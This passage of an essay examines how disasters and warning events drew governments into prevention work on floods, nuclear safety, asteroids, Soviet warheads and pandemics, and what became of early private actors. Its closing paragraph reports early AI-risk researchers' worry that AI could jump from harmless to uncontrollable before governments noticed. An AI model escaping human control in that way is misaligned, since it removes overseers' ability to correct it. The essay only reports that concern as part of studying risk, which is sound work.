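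Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris from a whole town did no better than preparedness, even though everyone could see the clearing. So voters may ignore prevention partly because they can't see the disaster that didn't happen, but visibility doesn't seem to be the full explanation. This is bad news for work on existential risk, because almost none of it can take the form of payments to individuals.

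Voters were passing up a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two presidential terms, an extra $6.7 million, would have reduced damage in the following term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so this would have saved about $49.4 million, or about $7.37 for each extra dollar spent. Flood walls last longer than one term, though they wear out. Assuming 6% wear a year and 4% interest, each extra dollar would have saved about $15 in total.

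The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% range, calculated from its standard error, of about $1.60 to $13 saved in a single term for each dollar spent on preparedness. The figures are also averages, and if governments build the most urgent defences first, the next one will save less. But even $1.60 is more than the dollar spent, and over the period the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

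Living with disasters doesn't seem to make people much keener on prevention. Surveys have found that Americans in areas prone to wildfires or hurricanes are no more willing than others to support spending on preparedness. A warning event may lead the public to demand compensation instead of the prevention an early actor hopes for.

### How long a flood stays in mind

People also neglect prevention when their own homes are at risk. Ordinary home insurance in the United States doesn't cover floods, so each year homeowners decide whether to buy a separate policy at a price set by the federal government. The economist Justin Gallagher tracked these purchases in communities across the country over 18 years, a period with 643 floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. Floods have almost no effect on the price of a policy and their timing is largely a matter of chance, so a change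 in purchases after a flood is a reasonable measure of how much it changed people's minds.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that the share of homeowners with insurance rose immediately after a flood, peaking 9% above its usual level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years he could no longer detect any effect. The same pattern followed if another flood came.

The size of the jump is strange because most American communities have decades of flood records, so one more flood should barely change estimates of the risk. If a town has flooded five times in 50 years, the estimated risk is 10% a year, and a sixth flood the following year raises it only to about 12%. A homeowner who remembers just the last ten years, with one flood in them, would go from 10% to 18%. After forgetting both floods, the same person would think the risk was close to zero. Gallagher's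 data fit this kind of pattern much better than they fit homeowners who use the whole record.

Some of this decline may occur because newcomers who never saw the flood replace residents who remember it, rather than because residents forget. Insurance fell back to its usual level faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers explain part of the decline. Governments also lose people who remember an event when ministers leave office and officials change jobs.

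Later estimates for places where flood insurance is voluntary are similar. They show a rise of about 7% in the year after a disaster declaration, and the rise disappears within five years. But when the economist Natalie Rickard used data on Facebook friendships to study households whose friends had experienced floods, she found that they bought more insurance and that the increase was highly persistent. Perhaps hearing about a friend's flood makes people reconsider their own risk in a way that a local flood does not, but the two results come from different methods and nobody has reconciled them.

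### When one firm's accident threatens the rest

Firms can have a more lasting reason to respond than voters, because an accident at one company may ruin its whole industry. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. By December, the American nuclear industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants and help them improve.

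INPO's chairman, William Lee, explained the decision to federal regulators the following March. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), a transcript of the meeting, he said the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned that this was wrong. He said the companies now understood their "interdependence" for safety and for the future of nuclear energy in the country.

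Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 26 companies $1 billion, because the public would turn against nuclear power. The weakest company could spend $100 million on better training and reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point. That would save the company only $10 million on average, so it has no reason to spend the money. But it would save the 26 companies $260 million in total, so the other 25 should be willing to help pay for the training, or to pressure the weakest company until it pays.

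Countries and fishing fleets face the same problem and often fail to solve it, but the nuclear industry had the advantage of being small. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how INPO's members police one another. Every two years, a team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other companies, inspects each site. Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and tells them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. A 5 leads to a shutdown, though no plant has received one since the late 1980s.

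The companies face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer charges less for sites with good grades, and a company that left INPO would probably lose its cover. INPO's budget grew from $11 million in 1980 to $99 million in 2010, more than tripling after inflation. The companies still had to pay their dues long after voters had stopped thinking about Three Mile Island.

INPO gained this authority over time. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep at work, and were dissatisfied with the owner's response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered the plant to close. When the owner submitted a plan to reopen it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Other companies took INPO much more seriously after that. The episode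 also shows how much INPO relied on the regulator, the only body that could order the plant to shut.

Government pressure, as well as foresight, moved the industry to act. Two months before INPO opened, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island told companies to set and police their own standards and also called for strict government standards. Lee said that executives had started planning in April and May, before that report, but they must have known that doing less themselves would bring more regulation.

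### Did it make nuclear power safer?

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main scholarly study of INPO, presents it as a surprising success, and the oil spill commission largely agreed. The government was also changing its rules, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from INPO. Critics thought the government had changed too little. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a senior official at the regulator who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The same report cites the regulator's estimate of a roughly 50% chance of another severe accident within twenty years. No American reactor melted down in the two decades after the report came out, but with those odds the industry could have been lucky.

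POGO worried about a form of displacement in which firms' own efforts give a government an excuse to stay away. This has happened elsewhere. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It scrapped the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns and other banks had badly misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices. Electricity companies that opposed rules on toxic coal ash offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. An early actor who persuades an industry to police itself may therefore delay the government's entry.

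Some industries do not manage even this much. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the oil spill commission's view that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its "lowest-performing members". Oil companies had as much reason to worry about this as nuclear companies did. But according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization*, offshore work in the Gulf of Mexico involves about 75 well operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors, with different economic interests and no single association to represent them on safety. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the oil lobby and other trade groups created a Center for Offshore Safety, but it was not independent of the industry's lobbyists.

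Nuclear companies also had the advantage that most American electricity companies had regional monopolies in 1979, so one could lend its best engineers to another without losing customers. Firms racing to sell the same product would find that harder.

After a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Canadian chemical firms launched a safety scheme called Responsible Care, which has since spread to 53 countries. The American trade association can expel members that break its rules, but the pressure that matters seems to come from executives of leading firms, who push the others to comply at industry meetings.

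### Where the chain breaks

A warning event brings useful entry only if people notice it, blame the right cause, expect it to happen again, have a remedy, pay for the remedy and keep paying. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all six would happen about a quarter of the time.

*Noticing* depends heavily on the media. Gallagher found that local television stations ran three times as many stories about floods when a flood disaster was declared in their area. Insurance purchases in dry communities that received the same stations rose by a third as much as in the flooded ones, and the effect lasted six years. Distance from the water made no difference within a station's area. Dry communities near a flood also bought more insurance, but this effect mostly disappeared once he accounted for television. A near miss that produces no pictures may therefore go unnoticed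 even by people nearby. Kingdon thought that even a major event might not hold attention on a crowded agenda unless it confirmed an existing worry.

People can notice a disaster and still blame the wrong thing. After the Loma Prieta earthquake in California in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics attacked the federal government for failing to help victims properly. Slow aid was a real failing, but it hadn't caused the buildings to collapse. Federal Emergency Management Agency officials told Healy and Malhotra that the criticism was one reason the government came to concentrate on relief. Relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of damage in the period before the 1988 election to 59 cents in the period before the 2004 election.

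The third link is *judging the danger likely to recur*, and here people can overreact as well as underreact. Gallagher found that homeowners who saw a flood on the television news bought the same amount of extra insurance whether or not the flooded community had a flood history like their own. If they had been learning about their own risk, they should have responded more to floods in similar places. People who had been flooded themselves reacted no more to costly floods than to less costly ones. Some homeowners may have bought more cover than they needed, especially as the government charges most of them 30–40% more than the expected damage. A government that overreacts may spend heavily on a danger it doesn't face, and then cut back when nothing happens.

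People often choose the remedy that is easiest to buy. Raising a house above flood level prevents damage, while insurance only pays for it. Rickard found that four years after households learned of the risk, they were about fourteen times more likely to have taken out insurance than to have raised their homes. Insurance is much cheaper to start, and for many families it may be the sensible choice. A government in a hurry may likewise favour a stockpile it can order this month over a laboratory reform that takes five years.

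Funding for prevention hardly responded to disasters in Healy and Malhotra's data. When damage in a county rose by 1%, relief spending rose by about 0.07%, but preparedness spending did not change measurably, even though official policy until 1995 tied much of the money for preventing future damage to recent disasters. Relief also went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party at the previous election, while preparedness spending did not. Politicians probably did not expect preparedness spending to win votes, since they did not steer it towards their supporters.

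Even when the money comes, someone has to sustain it. Flood insurance lapses if the owner doesn't pay the next premium, so every household has to decide again each year, with a fainter memory of the flood. Gallagher suggests that automatic renewal or multi-year contracts could keep more people insured, though he adds that this might not help everyone because prices are high. INPO had a similar arrangement. Its members made one decision in 1979, and after that leaving was harder than staying. An early actor who has a few months of public attention may do better to use it to seek a law with permanent funding than a larger budget that politicians have to approve again every year.

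### Preparing for the last disaster

A response can survive all these steps and still protect people against the wrong event. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government greatly increased its grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Including those grants, preparedness spending rose from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 in the three years before the 2004 election. Excluding them, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. The government had cut its defences against common disasters such as hurricanes while it prepared for another rare terrorist attack. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in the summer of 2005, though the missing dollar per person would not have saved the city.

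The oil industry made a similar mistake over a longer period. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989 and spilled more than a quarter of a million barrels of oil. By most of the tests above, the response succeeded. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, and in 1992 Exxon introduced a strict safety system that it was still using two decades later. But the government and the industry concentrated on transporting oil and cleaning up after tankers. The oil spill commission concluded that they had made too little effort to apply the lessons to deepwater drilling, which caused the next major American spill, Deepwater Horizon, in 2010.

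Existential risks make this mistake more dangerous, because a warning event is by definition smaller than the catastrophe it warns of, and may be a different kind of event. Suppose a modified flu virus escapes from a laboratory and kills 10,000 people. Stockpiling vaccine against that virus would prepare a government for a repeat of the same accident. Stricter rules for every laboratory and a network that can detect unfamiliar viruses would also help against a pathogen designed to kill billions. But in the weeks after the escape, the vaccine would be much easier to explain to a frightened public, and it might be the only proposal available unless someone had already worked out the broader plan.

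## What happened to early actors when governments arrived?

A few people worked on asteroids, Soviet nuclear weapons and pandemics before governments spent much on preventing these dangers. Governments eventually got involved in all three cases, which makes the histories useful but unrepresentative, because people write books about plans that became laws and hardly anyone remembers those that were never adopted. We also can't check what governments would have done without the early actors. The closest we can get is to look at what officials already wanted, what they lacked, and how quickly they acted once they had it.

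### Asteroids

In 1973 the astronomers Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker began photographing the sky from Palomar Observatory in California, looking for asteroids that cross Earth's orbit. In the 1980s the Spacewatch project at the University of Arizona replaced photographic plates with electronic detectors and used software to pick out moving objects. Small NASA grants provided some of the money, but no government had assigned anyone to find dangerous asteroids.

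In 1992 NASA published the results of a workshop it had held on the problem. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), participants judged that objects more than a kilometre wide posed the greatest hazard and that a proper survey could find most of them within a decade.

In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark scars, some about as wide as the Earth. Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and David Levy had discovered the comet the year before, while searching for asteroids at Palomar. The early actors had therefore discovered the warning event themselves, giving the world's observatories more than a year to prepare. On 3 August, twelve days after the last impact, the science committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every comet and asteroid over a kilometre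 wide that crosses the Earth's orbit. This was essentially the 1992 plan. NASA opened a programme office in 1998 and aimed to find 90% of these objects within a decade.

NASA spent only $4 million a year on the search for near-Earth objects from 2002 to 2009. Yet by 2014 it had found about 95% of those over a kilometre wide.

Smaller asteroids are much harder to see, and there are far more of them. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. For the next five years the search cost less than NASA headquarters spent on staff travel, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. NASA had found about 10% of these asteroids by 2014. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) put the figure at about 45% in April 2025.

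The cheap part of the search was probably the most valuable for reducing existential risk. NASA estimates that a 140-metre object hits the Earth about once every 5,000 years and devastates a region. An object over a kilometre wide, which could harm the whole planet, hits about once in a million years. NASA dealt with most of the danger from these larger objects on a few million dollars a year, before the large budgets came. An early actor who expected those budgets and waited would have missed the work that mattered most for humanity's survival.

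The budget began to grow in 2010, when the White House proposed a fivefold increase. It reached $20.5 million in the 2013 financial year, $40 million in 2014 and $150 million by 2019.

On 15 February 2013, during this growth, an 18-metre meteor exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of about 30 atomic bombs. It blew out windows and injured more than 1,000 people. The meteor cannot explain all of the growth, because the White House had proposed the first big increase three years earlier. The budget doubled in the year after the explosion, but President Obama also wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and NASA had to find a suitable one. The news site SpacePolicyOnline, in *NASA IG*, attributed the growth up to 2014 partly to this mission and partly to the goal Congress had set in 2005.

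The meteor was also a poor match for the programme. A complete catalogue of 140-metre asteroids would not have included it.

NASA paid for several of the early surveys to continue, so their astronomers mostly kept working, with more money and better instruments. Their discoveries, though, were almost entirely substitute work, because modern telescopes would have found nearly all of the same objects. Astronomers knew of fewer than 500 near-Earth objects in 1998 and more than 38,000 by April 2025, so the early finds make up just over 1% of the present catalogue. The search methods and the 1992 plan had more lasting value. Large digital cameras were coming anyway, so governments would probably have begun a survey at some point, but without the plan the House committee would have had nothing so specific to request two weeks after the comet.

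### The private telescope that never flew

The B612 Foundation, which scientists and former astronauts founded in 2002, tried to do the government's job itself. In 2012 it announced that it would use donations to build Sentinel, a space telescope that would search for asteroids by their heat. NASA agreed to provide technical help and the use of its antennas, but no money.

Scientific American reported that Sentinel needed roughly $30–40 million a year. At the end of 2013, the foundation had less than $1 million in total assets, according to a tax filing that SpaceNews examined. NASA ended the agreement in 2015. Ed Lu, the foundation's chief executive, said that large private space projects had always struggled to raise money, and promised to continue. The foundation later gave up on Sentinel and now develops software that finds asteroids in existing telescope images.

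NASA did not displace Sentinel by funding a rival. In 2015 the rival telescope, NEOCam, was only a proposal, and its team was waiting to hear whether it had made NASA's first shortlist. But some donors may have held back because they expected NASA to build something similar eventually. NASA did later take up NEOCam, which became NEO Surveyor, and approved its final design and construction in November 2022.

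NEO Surveyor's budget is $1.6 billion, which would have covered Sentinel's yearly needs for at least forty years. A project this expensive is a bad choice for a charity that expects a government to want the same thing, because the charity can't afford to finish it and a partly built telescope can't find any asteroids.

Announcing a project can also do harm if the project is never finished. In Varian's model, a later giver reduces its contribution by the amount the early one has already given. If NASA had delayed its own telescope because it expected Sentinel, and Sentinel then failed, the world would have had neither telescope during the delay. It isn't clear whether NASA did this. A charity in this position could reduce the danger by telling the government early and honestly how much money it has raised.

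Even NASA's commitment has been unsteady. In 2022 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, endorsed the NEO Surveyor telescope while NASA's budget request proposed delaying it by two years, as SpacePolicyOnline reported in *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. The new schedule moved the launch from 2026 to 2028 and increased the cost from its earlier $1 billion. After launch, the telescope will need 10 to 12 years to reach the target Congress set for 2020. In May 2025 NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant and one contractor assisting, and the NASA Office of Inspector General complained that little had changed since 2014, when a single official ran the programme. About six in ten Americans say that watching for asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, so the shortage doesn't come from lack of public support.

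### Soviet nuclear weapons

Since the 1940s, government work on nuclear weapons had mostly meant building them. Far fewer people had studied what would happen to an arsenal if the country that owned it collapsed.

Two American foundations paid for much of that research. The Carnegie Corporation of New York began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a think tank, between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. By 1991 researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford were working out how the United States and the Soviet Union could work together to secure nuclear weapons. A Harvard team led by Ashton Carter wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how control over about 27,000 weapons might break down.

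The warning event was the failed coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) collects participants' accounts of the next four months. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev soon after the coup and came home convinced that the United States had to help. He and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed up to $1 billion for humanitarian aid and for securing weapons. Many in Congress saw the plan as charity for an enemy, the White House gave it little support, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

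Six days later, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and two other researchers to meet Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Carter presented the Harvard study, then stayed behind with the senators' staff to draft a new bill. On 21 November he repeated the briefing over breakfast for 16 senators. The Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, approving $500 million. (Carter and his colleague William Perry later dated the vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving.) President George H. W. Bush signed the final law on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. It let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million from its existing budget on securing and destroying the weapons.

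Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly. In its own account, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) credits the study with leading to the law.

Several things had changed by the time a similar bill passed, twelve days after the first one failed. Carter had given his briefing, Lugar's support had made the plan bipartisan, and the new bill put weapons ahead of humanitarian aid. Soviet officials were also in Washington asking for help, and one expert whom Soskis cites said that none of it would have happened without them. But their warnings can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet deputy minister for atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, told senators about the problem in late October, and Nunn and Aspin still had to withdraw their plan three weeks later.

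Nunn had worried about the Soviet arsenal for years, and his staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived, so he did not get the idea from the foundations. A former member of the Harvard group, later a senior US official, said that without the study Congress "may not have had the content" for its response. The official also thought that the researchers could not have turned their ideas into law without Nunn and Lugar, and that the researchers and senators might never have connected if they had not already known each other. Hamburg had been bringing them together at meetings for years.

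Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed something similar without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. If he is right, the foundations mostly made the law pass sooner. Congress was about to finish for the year, so the next chance would have been in 1992. Suppose the law would otherwise have come six months later, and that without it there was a 2% chance each year of someone stealing or selling a Soviet warhead. The 2% is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure. The foundations then averted at most about a 1% chance of a theft or sale. This is an upper limit because the Pentagon was slow to spend the money, and the law couldn't make the warheads more secure until it did.

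The Brookings grant cost $5 million, and by Lugar's count the programme had eliminated 7,514 warheads and 768 long-range missiles by December 2009. Even a 1% reduction would have been a bargain. The foundations can't take full credit for the programme's results if the law would have passed anyway, and the Pentagon had other uses for the money. Soskis relied mostly on participants' memories and the foundations' own publications, and both the participants and the foundations had reason to think the meeting mattered.

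The early actors still had a role after governments arrived. In March 1992 Carnegie paid for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with Carter, Perry and Hamburg. Afterwards Nunn and Lugar persuaded Congress to widen the programme. Perry later became Secretary of Defense, and Carter the assistant secretary in charge of the programme. The US government later began helping Russia to shrink its weapons complex and move nuclear scientists into civilian work. Carnegie supported an independent council that pressed for this work and advised on it, starting with a $25,000 grant before the council had charitable status, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2010).

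This programme lasted, although attention usually fades after a disaster. According to Russia Matters, the programme kept its support through several changes of president, and George W. Bush doubled its funding after the attacks of September 2001. It mostly ended in the 2010s because Russia no longer wanted it.

### When the funders left

Private funders were less steady than the government. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994, according to figures from a former MacArthur vice president quoted in *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025). Government entry in 1991 can't explain the fall between 1984 and 1988. Persbo and Seyle suggest other reasons: some funders thought arms control had stalled, many analysts doubted that private money had done much to end the Cold War, and civil wars and terrorism seemed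 more pressing.

The MacArthur Foundation stayed much longer, providing $460 million over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. It then began a five-year, $100 million programme aimed at ending the production of material for nuclear weapons. An evaluation in 2020 found that the grants had done significant good but offered no clear path to the programme's main goals. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million.

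MacArthur therefore left because it didn't expect to succeed, not because someone else had taken over. Its departure is still relevant to displacement because it shows how much of a large funder's money others replace. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues, including about $15 million from MacArthur. (MacArthur put its own share higher, at around 45%.) Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on global risks, had announced a new programme of about $10 million a year, so Toma expected annual private funding to fall by about $5 million, to $42 million, once MacArthur's last grants ran out. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* put the gap at more than $7 million.

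On Toma's figures, Longview, a newcomer, replaced two-thirds of the money MacArthur withdrew. If Longview came because MacArthur was leaving, then MacArthur's presence had been keeping Longview's $10 million a year out of the field, and MacArthur's own $15 million had raised the total by only $5 million. If Longview would have come anyway, MacArthur's departure reduced the field's funding by the full $15 million. The figures fit both explanations. In the first case, we would also have to subtract the good Longview's $10 million would have done elsewhere, perhaps in work on pandemics or AI.

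A total can also hide losses. MacArthur made large, multi-year grants that recipients could spend as they chose, and some of the groups it supported had few other donors. Toma was very confident that its exit would cause an exodus of experts, some of whom might never return. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* described nuclear groups as the hardest hit by MacArthur's recent departures, because they had so few other funders. However, the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* reported that many of the field's core organisations had made progress in finding new money.

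By 2025 Persbo and Seyle were describing a funding crisis. That April, Carnegie and several partners, including Longview and Founders Pledge, launched a joint fund of up to $10.2 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Its first round drew nearly 500 applications. The funders found more than $68 million of promising proposals but could pay for only $5.4 million, or about 8%, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. They issued a second call in May 2026. These figures suggest that extra money could still be put to good use, but they can't confirm Toma's forecast because they measure demand, not the field's total budget.

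Carnegie is now the largest private funder in the field. It has given about $180 million since 1983, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Longview now pays researchers to prepare new proposals for when politicians want them, which is much the same service that Carter's team provided in 1991.

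Toma also compares the $42 million a year that private donors would soon be giving with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government spends on nuclear weapons. Most government spending in this area pays for working weapons, which doesn't replace research on how to avoid using them. Counting both sums as spending on "nuclear security" would therefore make the field look extremely crowded when it isn't.

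### Anthrax letters and smallpox vaccine

D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a centre at Johns Hopkins University in 1998 to study how the United States could defend its civilians against biological attack. The government had already begun to take an interest, and in 1999 it started a national stockpile of medicines. In June 2001 the centre helped run an exercise called Dark Winter, in which former officials had to respond to a smallpox attack and soon ran out of vaccine. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president.

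In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. American spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $600 million that year to about $4 billion in 2002, and stayed in the billions. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had no other market.

In November 2001, the government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine for $428 million, one of its first large purchases. The letters had contained anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. But experts had spent three years explaining why the country needed smallpox vaccine, and officials were now willing to listen. As with the asteroid survey, the early actors had a plan ready when an event made people care about the general subject, even though the plan didn't fit the event well.

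The government hired Henderson that same month to run a new office of public health preparedness, so he was not displaced. His centre carried on without him and still exists.

The new money changed the work of researchers who did not want to join the biodefence effort. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the National Institutes of Health had diverted research from common diseases to rare ones that terrorists might use. The agency replied that most of the biodefence money was new and had not come from the microbiologists' grants. The NAACP had a similar experience, although in this case the scientists could refuse the money and the government paid for far more research overall.

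The expansion may also have added to the danger. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the question. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside a laboratory, and the government responded by building more laboratories and training more people to handle deadly microbes. Early actors who want a government to enter should care about what it will do, because its greater resources allow it to make much larger mistakes than a small research centre could.

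### A vaccine fund after Ebola

By 2005, Canadian government scientists had shown that their Ebola vaccine protected monkeys. But Ebola outbreaks had been small and had struck poor countries, so no large company saw a reason to pay for human trials, and the vaccine went unused for most of a decade. The epidemic that began in West Africa in late 2013 killed more than 11,000 people. A trial in Guinea showed in 2015 that the vaccine worked very well, but by then the worst of the epidemic was over.

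The early Canadian work nearly failed for lack of a later actor. Once one arrived, the work saved years, because nobody could have invented and tested a vaccine from scratch in the time available.

In July 2015 the vaccine scientists Stanley Plotkin and Adel Mahmoud, with Jeremy Farrar of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, proposed a $2 billion fund to take vaccines through early trials before an epidemic started. In January 2017 the governments of Germany, Japan and Norway joined Wellcome and the Gates Foundation to launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) with $460 million. This was less than a quarter of the proposed sum, but it came only eighteen months after the proposal. The private funders stayed when the governments arrived. Because governments and private funders put money into the same organisation, neither group could easily treat the other's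 contribution as a reason to leave.

Governments had reason to create something like CEPI even without the proposal, because the epidemic had embarrassed them and several official reviews were calling for more research. But similar calls after earlier outbreaks had not produced a fund. The proposal probably mattered more than the Hopkins centre did in 2001, when the government was certain to spend heavily on biodefence regardless of advice.

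### COVID-19 and the money that never came

CEPI was ready when COVID-19 appeared. On 23 January 2020, a week before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, it announced funding for three vaccine projects, including one by the American company Moderna. It was already paying the University of Oxford to develop a vaccine against MERS, a related disease, using the method that Oxford then applied to COVID-19.

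Governments soon outspent CEPI. The American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, had a budget of more than $10 billion, over twenty times what CEPI had at its launch. CEPI's early grants to companies therefore seem largely to have substituted for government funding, because governments would have paid for the same vaccines within weeks. But a vaccine that arrived even slightly earlier would still have saved many lives, since COVID-19 was killing more than 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021.

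Work from before the pandemic was much harder to replace. In 2017 a team that included American government scientists published a way to hold a coronavirus protein in the shape that vaccines need. Moderna used this method and gave its first volunteer an injection about nine weeks after Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence. No amount of spending in 2020 could have replaced the years of research behind the method. Many of these early actors worked for the government, in laboratories that few politicians had heard of, so "before the government arrived" can mean before ministers and budget committees took an interest.

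In September 2021 the Biden administration published a plan to prepare for the next pandemic with vaccines, tests, early warning and protective equipment, at a cost of $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. The president's budget request the following spring included $81.7 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, and the next year's request included $20 billion. Congress did not provide any of these sums. It had spent trillions of dollars responding to COVID-19 but had already dropped the much smaller amount for prevention from the Build Back Better bill.

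Other governments were not much keener. In March 2022, when COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a day, CEPI asked donors for $3.5 billion and got pledges of about $1.5 billion.

Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness at the end of 2022, but the Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025. That May, World Health Organization member states adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States. In August, the US health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines like Moderna's. The United States completed its withdrawal from the organization in January 2026.

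Governments did move into pandemic work, but their spending during the COVID-19 emergency was a poor guide to what they would spend once it was over. Someone who decided in 2020 that the work no longer needed private money, because governments had finally understood the danger, would have been badly wrong by 2026.

### Three kinds of arrival

| | Asteroids | Soviet nuclear weapons | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
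| Early actors | A few astronomers | Researchers funded by Carnegie and MacArthur | Biodefence and vaccine researchers |
| Main events | Comet hits Jupiter (1994), Chelyabinsk (2013) | Failed coup and Soviet collapse (1991) | Anthrax letters (2001), Ebola (2013–16), COVID-19 |
| Money that followed | NASA budget of $4 million in 2009, $150 million by 2019 | Up to $400 million in the first law | Biodefence up from about $0.6 billion to $4 billion in a year; $460 million for CEPI |
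| What early actors did next | Continued with NASA's money; B612 gave up its telescope | Some ran the programme; MacArthur left decades later | Joined the government or worked alongside it |
| Would governments have come anyway? | Probably, but later | Probably, but later | Yes in 2001 and 2020; less likely for CEPI |

Governments entered more slowly than the table suggests. Nunn and Lugar got their law within four months of the coup, but the first big increase in NASA's budget came sixteen years after the comet. The difference may be that a collapsing Soviet Union threatened the senators' own voters that winter, while Congress could always put off spending on asteroids until a later budget. NASA also managed well at first without more money, because the largest asteroids were cheap to find.

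Early actors lost most when they made the same thing that the government later bought, such as a list of asteroids or a COVID-19 vaccine. Their plans fared better. The House committee, the Senate and the health department each took up a proposal written before the event, usually with help from the people who wrote it. These cases are famous, so they surely make this look more common than it is, and there may be dozens of researchers whose briefings changed no votes for each one who succeeded as Carter did.

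Governments hired several of the early actors, which seems to have increased their influence. Carter had far more power over Soviet weapons at the Pentagon than he had at Harvard. But hiring also leaves fewer outside critics, who are needed to notice when an official programme falls behind. NASA missed its 2020 deadline by a wide margin, and pandemic budgets shrank within a few years of the worst pandemic in a century. Carnegie kept paying for outside experts after 1991, when it could reasonably have considered its work done, so they were available to advise when the programme's needs changed.

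## Have AI incidents brought later actors in?

For years, the people who worried most about AI did not expect a warning event. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the development of AI more capable than people, and in 2005 it turned to the dangers instead. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute thought AI progress would probably accelerate very sharply at some point. They compare this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that went from playing Go badly to outplaying world champions after a few dozen hours of training. If general intelligence could jump like that, AI might go from harmless to uncontrollable before any government noticed, and early actors would get no help.

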